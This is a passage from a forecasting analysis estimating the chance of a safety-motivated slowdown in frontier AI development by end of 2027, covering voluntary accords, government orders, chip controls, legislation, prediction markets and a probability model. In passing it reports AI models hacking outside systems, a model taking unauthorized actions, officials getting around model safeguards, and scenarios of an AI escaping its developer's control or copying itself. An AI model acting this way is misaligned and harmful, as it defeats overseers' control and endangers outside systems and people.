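4. **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although it leaves open that the measures could become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

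None of the four layers limits how much computing power a company uses, how soon it trains its next model or how far it automates research, so a lab could double its pace of development and still pass an audit of every control.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. A New York Times report published on the day of the signing gives good reason to doubt self-policing. According to the report, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

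Still, the accord shows how quickly the president could organise a slowdown if he wanted one. All four American labs in the top five signed it, one more than the labs condition requires. A second accord that included a waiting period could meet that condition if the companies kept to it.

### The order against Claude Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). This cut off American users too, which the order did not require (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The company probably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. It called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026).

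The government's reason is less certain. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic said the government had not explained its security concern in any detail, according to *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The company and the administration were already in conflict because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls, still without an explanation, and Anthropic had restored access, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

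The order could meet the question's requirement for an explicit connection to safety if weak safeguards were the reason for it, as reported. It does not meet the requirement on the pace of development, because it only took finished models offline, for less than three weeks. It may also have disrupted the company's own research then, because American export rules normally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

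The episode matters more as a precedent, because it shows that the executive branch can take a frontier model off the market within days, without a new law. A president who became frightened of AI could use the same powers for longer, so sudden American restraint is more likely than the slow progress of legislation suggests.

### Limits on chip sales to China

The American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, introduced in 2022, probably does more than any other government measure to slow a frontier developer. The Commerce Department tightened it again in November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence but had ordered few because it wanted to build its own chip industry.

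The chip rules are a substantial barrier, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, a security motive that also supports faster development at home. A resolver who counted the rules as an American barrier would still need barriers in two more countries, and would have trouble crediting AI safety campaigners with a policy they did not lead.

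### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed real constraints. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also need a law.

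All unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections improves the chance of hearings and votes, but Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes in American history. Supporters could instead attach a limit to a defence or spending bill that Trump wanted to sign. A federal limit on the pace of frontier AI development by the end of 2027 depends on Trump changing his mind or on many Republicans voting against him.

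Congress could also weaken existing rules. Some Republicans want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which suggests that state laws have support in both parties.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law on frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

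Legislators plainly passed SB 53 for safety reasons, but it doesn't slow development. A lab can train any model it likes if it publishes the required documents. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

SB 53 could help a slowdown indirectly, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day training delay into that plan, California law would require the company to follow it. The fine would be too small to deter the company much, but an official finding that it had broken its word might deter it more.

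### Rules in Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of the existing laws, but it does not limit the speed of training. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European lawmakers have postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

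China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security since 2023. These rules protect political control as well as users. They exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they can delay a launch without delaying development. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one aim, but the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register such exports in advance until the final list takes effect. These controls could slow the spread of Chinese technology abroad while still letting Chinese labs continue their work at home.

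South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks, but the maximum fines are small and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. India relies on voluntary guidelines and existing law. Britain has no general AI law either, and Burnham wants international principles to come before a domestic bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

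The American, Indian and British governments prefer voluntary rules or are waiting for others to act. Unless one of them changes its position, at most two of the five countries, China and South Korea, can meet the regulation condition.

### Limits on data centres

Local opposition has blocked or delayed many American data centres. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year, and other towns and counties have followed. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres until November 2027, which would have been the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors feared the midterm results would slow construction further.

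These limits could restrict computing power more directly than any safety law does. But residents mostly object to electricity prices, water use and noise, not to the dangers of AI. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is a partial exception because its sponsors also cite the dangers of advanced AI.

Developers can also build elsewhere. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, many companies built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Because a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, even a national ban in 2027 would mostly reduce the computing power available after the market question closes.

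### The measures against the two conditions

No measure in the table meets its condition, and most would not meet it even with more signatories. The last column gives the date each measure took effect or, if it is pending, the earliest date it could realistically take effect.

| Measure | Limits frontier development? | Is safety the reason? | Condition | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Yes | Agreement | Agreed September 2026 |
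| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI | No, only military use | Yes | Agreement | Announced November 2026 |
| Paris Call | No | Yes | Agreement | Signed November 2026 |
| UN framework | No text yet | Yes | Agreement | November 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | No text yet | Yes | Agreement | Probably late 2027 |
| White House accord | No | Yes | Regulation, if it became law | Signed September 2026, no date for a law |
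| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, only access | Partly, by press reports | Regulation | June 2026, lifted by 1 July |
| US limits on chip sales to China | Yes, in China | Mainly rivalry | Regulation | In force since 2022 |
| Federal waiting period | Yes | Yes | Regulation | Early 2027, if Trump signed or Congress overrode him |
| Federal halt to data centres | Yes, after a delay | Partly | Regulation | Early 2027 on the same terms, with most effects after the deadline |
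| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Yes | Regulation, but only in two states | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No | Partly | Neither, under the current ranking | Fines for model developers since August 2026 |
| China's chatbot rules and draft export controls | No | Partly | Regulation | 2023, and no final date for the export list |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | Partly | Regulation | January 2026, with fines from 2027 at the earliest |
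| Local limits on data centres | Slightly | Rarely | Regulation, but only locally | Some already in force |

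## Making the estimate and checking it against other forecasts

In early December 2026, none of the market question's three conditions holds. A forecaster can estimate the chance that two of them will hold by 31 December 2027 either from the record of past campaigns or from the conditions themselves. Both methods estimate the probability of the same event, so the forecaster should compare the results rather than multiply them.

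### Starting from the base rate

Past campaigns suggest a 2% to 3% chance of strict success in the time left. Adjusting the midpoint, 2.5%, for the ways AI differs from earlier technologies, including the recent incidents and company leaders' appeals, lowers it to between 1% and 1.3%. The more cautious adjustment multiplies the base rate by about 0.4. Applying it to the whole defensible range of base rates, 1% to 8%, gives 0.4% to about 3%.

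This estimate needs no separate discount for materiality, because strict success already requires a measurable slowdown. Its weakness is that none of the past campaigns was trying to meet the market's conditions. For example, labs could slow down a great deal without any government acting, and the market would still resolve no.

### Why the conditions are not independent

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances that the agreement, labs and regulation conditions hold. If they are independent, the chance that at least two hold is:

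*ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*

With 5%, 25% and 8%, purely for illustration, this gives 3.5%.

The formula assumes that meeting one condition would not make the others more likely, but an agreement between governments could make it easier for labs to slow down. Fortune reported in July that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Such a deal would give each lab some assurance that its foreign rivals were slowing down too. A frightening incident could also push governments and labs to act at the same time.

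Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe incident, which would raise all three chances.

| | With a severe incident (20%) | Without one (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Labs | 70% | 13.75% | 25% |
| Regulation | 30% | 2.5% | 8% |
| At least two | 32.6% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

The overall chance of each condition is the same as before, but the chance of at least two has doubled. About 94% of that doubled chance comes from the scenario with an incident. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort estimating how likely an incident is, and what would follow it, than refining the separate chances of the three conditions.

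### The chance of a severe incident

A severe incident here means one that involves an AI model escaping its developer's control or helping an attacker, and that a leading government treats as a national emergency. No incident since March 2023 has reached that level, not even the Hugging Face attack. A severe incident would also have to happen by about the end of September 2027 to leave governments and labs three months to respond.

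Sevilla and Erdil's formula, applied to 3.7 years without a severe incident, gives an 18% chance of one by then. The formula adds one imaginary incident to the record, and adding half of one instead lowers the chance to 9.5%. The formula was a poor guide to when campaigns succeed because there were good reasons to expect a long wait. Those reasons don't apply to incidents, which should become more likely as models improve. The central estimate below is 15%.

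### The chance of each condition

Of the seven treaty campaigns, only the one against blinding lasers produced a signed treaty within five years. With the Jeffreys correction, that gives a probability of 18.8% over five years, or 4.3% in the time left. Rivalry between the United States and China is a reason to halve that figure, which gives about 2% for the agreement condition if there is no incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote July's proposal for a verified slowdown, also has low expectations. He told Axios that it was still worth recommending even if the audience would probably not listen.

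A severe incident might raise the chance of an agreement to 12%. The Cuban missile crisis led quickly to a treaty, but governments had already been negotiating one for years.

The labs condition is the easiest to meet. On a generous reading, OpenAI and Anthropic already count, so one more lab is enough. There is perhaps a 50% chance that Google or another top-five lab will carry out a similar delay without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its delay, which should encourage other labs. But delays of a few weeks are hard to call significant, and the chance that a resolver would accept all three is at most 30%. Multiplying the two chances gives 15%. After a severe incident, more labs would stop, and for longer, so both chances might rise to about 75%, which gives roughly 55%.

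The regulation condition is the hardest to meet without an incident. China and South Korea have rules that a generous resolver might count, but neither country limits the pace of development, and a third country would still have to act, which suggests a probability of about 1%. After an incident, the American executive could impose controls within days, as it did with Fable 5, and other governments might follow. Three countries would still have to put substantial barriers into effect within months, so 12% is a reasonable estimate.

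### Combining them

The low and high columns show how far a reasonable forecaster could move each input. Cells with three figures list the values for agreement, labs and regulation, in that order.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incident by the end of September 2027 | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Conditions after an incident | 5%, 35%, 5% | 12%, 55%, 12% | 25%, 75%, 25% |
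| Conditions without one | 0.5%, 6%, 0.5% | 2%, 15%, 1% | 5%, 30%, 3% |
| **At least two conditions hold** | 0.3% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| The slowdown is material | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| It passes the test for safety and advocacy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Chance of yes** | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% |

In the central column, the overall chances of the three conditions are 3.5%, 21% and 2.7%. If they were independent, the chance that at least two hold would be 1.3%, so the link through incidents nearly doubles the result to 2.4%. The conditions may also influence each other directly, as when a treaty leads to domestic laws. But even the strongest possible link could not raise the result above about 6%, because at least one of the two government conditions must hold, and their chances add up to 6.2%.

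The discount for materiality is large because of timing. Governments might sign an agreement in November 2027, for example, too late for anyone to measure its effect before the deadline. Accelerating progress could also hide a slowdown, because the slowdown is measured against the previous pace. But a resolver who had already accepted that three labs and three governments had acted would be reluctant to call the change immaterial. The estimate uses a 50% chance of materiality to account for both the measurement problems and this reluctance.

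The attribution discount is smaller. Campaigners have been asking for slower development since 2023, so most restraints that labs or governments adopt for safety reasons would pass the attribution test. Nolan writes that Anthropic's delay came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. It may have influenced the company, but Amodei gives other reasons for the delay, and a strict resolver could want better evidence of influence. The estimated chance of passing is therefore 80%.

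Setting every input to its low or high value at once exaggerates the uncertainty. Changing one group of inputs at a time shows which matter most:

| Inputs changed | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
| Chance of a severe incident | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Conditions after an incident | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Conditions without one | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| The two discounts together | 0.6% to 1.4% |

If the errors in these four groups are independent, they combine to about a factor of three in either direction. (The logarithm of the combined factor is found by squaring the logarithm of each ratio to the central estimate, adding the squares and taking the square root.) This gives a range of 0.3% to 3%, almost the same as the range from past campaigns. The best estimate is therefore about 1%.

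The two methods agree, but both rely on judgements informed by the same history and news, so they could share an error. Other people's forecasts are a better check.

### The 2023 forecasting workshop

In spring 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on AI policy. Aldred (2023) gives the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered each question. The deadlines for some questions have passed or soon will.

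| Forecast | Median | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes in the United States from 2023, until Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | None on American developers |
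| The United States and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Not so far |

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, jointly promised at an AI summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They went on to build much stronger models, so a promise of this kind is weak evidence of a slowdown.

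The participants underestimated the chance of reporting rules. Less than six months after the workshop, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. But the participants were right to think that actual limits were unlikely. These results suggest that governments ask for information much more readily than they restrict development.

If the chance was the same every year, the treaty forecast of 16% by the start of 2030 is equivalent to about 2.8% for the time left before the market question closes. The estimate here for the agreement condition is 3.5%. A treaty on transparency would be easier to accept than a limit, but the workshop's version required both superpowers, while any three of the five countries would satisfy the market question. The two figures are close enough that 3.5% doesn't look too low.

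Workshop participants also gave American limits on computing power by 2025 a 10% chance overall, and a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. They defined that as a disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Aldred reports that the idea of a warning shot making policy possible came up repeatedly.

The increases assumed here are larger than threefold, ranging from nearly four times for labs to 12 times for regulation. The difference is partly justified, because a national emergency is far worse than a disaster that makes a minister express concern. If an incident only tripled each chance, to 6%, 45% and 3%, the chance of yes would fall from 0.9% to 0.4%.

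Two Metaculus forecasts point the same way. Forecasters gave a 3% chance that a lab would pause training over a dangerous capability if a language model passed a test of its ability to survive and copy itself before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed in time, so Metaculus cancelled the first forecast, and the second resolved no. Only 28 people took part, and the test measured a dangerous ability rather than any harm.

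### Prices on a pause or a treaty

Most later forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 40 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies roughly a 40% chance. Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus asks people for probabilities without trading.

The best-known question on a pause is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). Metaculus asked whether any of the three would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance, and none of the labs announced such a pause in time. Manifold's copy, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 4% in early 2025 and at 12% at another point. We can't tell from one outcome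 which figure was best, but traders on a small market can evidently triple the probability or cut it sharply without much news.

Three markets on narrower events showed higher probabilities, and all three events seem to have happened. In early 2025, a Manifold market showed a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause capabilities research before 2027. In June 2026, Solflare showed a 13% chance that any of four labs would pause some AI research for safety before 2027, and OpenAI paused work on Astra that August. In May, another Manifold market showed a 25% chance that a large technology company would pause or limit AI development for safety, and Anthropic's pretraining delay appears to qualify.

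Traders therefore underestimated partial pauses by single labs. This is a reason to take the labs condition seriously, and it supports the 50% chance that a third lab will act. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone would call the delays significant, because a pause of any length counted under these contracts.

The most striking market price was a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training in October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported on 10 October. Anthropic does not seem to have paused in time. It announced its training delay on 30 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and the delay applied to a run due to start in November. A contract that expired on 31 October should therefore have settled as no.

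The traders were wrong about October but right that Anthropic was close to some kind of pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company stopped some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its test systems. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. How such contracts settle also depends heavily on their wording. This partial stop might count under a contract on "pausing training", unless the contract required all training to stop.

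In any case, 40% for one lab says little about a question that cannot resolve yes unless governments also act.

Prices on international limits are closer to the question, but the markets are tiny:

- Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave 6% in March 2026 to an agreement between at least the United States and China, before 2027, to restrict frontier research because of extinction risks. With less than a month left, no such agreement is in sight.
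- Manifold traders gave 5% in early 2025 to an international pause on large training runs being in effect on 1 January 2028, the day after the market question closes.
- Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% in March 2026, for a moratorium with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

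At a constant yearly rate, a 23% chance by the end of 2033 implies a chance of about 3.5% in the time left before the market question closes. All three figures are well above 1%, though none includes the discounts for materiality and attribution. Small, long-running markets also tend to overprice unlikely events. A trader who bets against a 5% chance risks 95 to win 5, a gain of about 5% after nearly three years, so few people bother to push the price down. These prices are a reason to keep the estimate from falling far below 1%, but they don't justify doubling it.

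AI models offer another check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Researchers don't yet know how well these forecasters handle conditional questions, such as what governments would do after an incident. Most of the chance of a yes depends on what governments would do in that case, so a reader who uses an AI forecaster would do better to ask for the conditional chances separately and then combine them.

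### What forecasters' mistakes about AI progress suggest

Forecasters have recently been badly wrong about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

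Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

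Todd's results don't show that forecasters are also underestimating the chance of a slowdown. The same forecasters were much better at predicting AI's effects on society than its benchmark scores. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A higher benchmark score requires only a better model, but changes in government or labour markets require moving many people who disagree. An international agreement is more like those slower social changes than like progress on benchmarks.

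Faster progress affects the forecast indirectly. More capable models can do more damage, so forecasters who underestimated capabilities may also have underestimated the chance of a severe incident. Raising that chance from 15% to 20% would raise the estimate from 0.9% to 1.2%. But faster progress also makes being ahead in the race more valuable, which could make companies and governments less willing to stop. On balance, faster progress probably raises the estimate slightly.

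In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, and Todd often made the mistake of forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters face the same choice about company restraint, which barely existed before July 2026. The central inputs are based on the labs continuing to delay some of their work, but not on this restraint spreading to governments. A forecaster who expects it to spread should use the high column for the conditions without an incident, which gives an estimate of 1.6%.

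### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same news twice. The 1% estimate already includes the Hugging Face attack, the leaders' appeals and the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a forecaster reads another article about the attack and the appeals and multiplies by the earlier factors of 1.5 and 2 again, the estimate will rise to 3% without any new information. Applying the materiality discount to the base-rate estimate is also double counting, but it makes the estimate too low.

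Forecasters also tend to count promises as slowdowns. Several leading labs joined each of the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the White House accord, but none of these agreements set a limit on development. Before raising an estimate, a forecaster should ask what the lab would have done without the promise. Moving computing power out of capabilities research would be good evidence of a slowdown, but a plan to test models more carefully would not.

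A less obvious error is to leave the estimate unchanged as time passes. If no severe incident has happened by the end of June 2027, the chance of one in the following three months will be about 5%, and the chance of yes will have fallen to about 0.4%, even if nothing else has changed.

### Events that should move the estimate

The table starts from the unrounded central estimate of 0.94% and changes one input at a time. A reader who disagrees with an assumed change can put another number into the formula.

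| Event | Assumed change | New chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incident in the first half of 2027 | Its chance becomes 100% | 5% |
| No severe incident by the end of September 2027 | Its chance becomes 0% | 0.2% |
| Three of the five countries sign a limit on some AI development | Agreement becomes 100% | 9% |
| A G20 draft with American support limits automated AI research | Agreement rises to 50% | 5% |
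| Trump and Xi agree to negotiate over the pace of development | Both agreement chances double | 1.4% |
| Congress passes a waiting period and it takes effect | Regulation rises to 30% | 3% |
| Google carries out a delay like Anthropic's | Labs rises to 30% without an incident and 75% after one | 1.3% |
| Three labs carry out slowdowns that a resolver would clearly accept | Labs becomes 100% | 2.4% |
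| Anthropic extends its training delay beyond January | Labs rises from 15% to 17.5% without an incident | 0.97% |
| OpenAI or Anthropic abandons its restraint | Both labs chances halve | 0.5% |
| METR's doubling time lengthens to six months or more after labs slow down | Materiality rises from 50% to 80% | 1.5% |

News from the labs changes the estimate only a little, and less than news from governments does. Even if three labs clearly slowed down, the question would probably resolve no, because a government condition would also have to be met.

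*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December and that Anthropic will extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress. An extension would make headlines but should change the forecast very little.

Several of these events could share a cause, so a forecaster should not multiply their effects. For example, if a severe incident led Google to pause and Trump to open negotiations, the 5% in the first row would already include much of what followed. The forecaster should then replace the chances after an incident with new ones based on what each lab and government had done.
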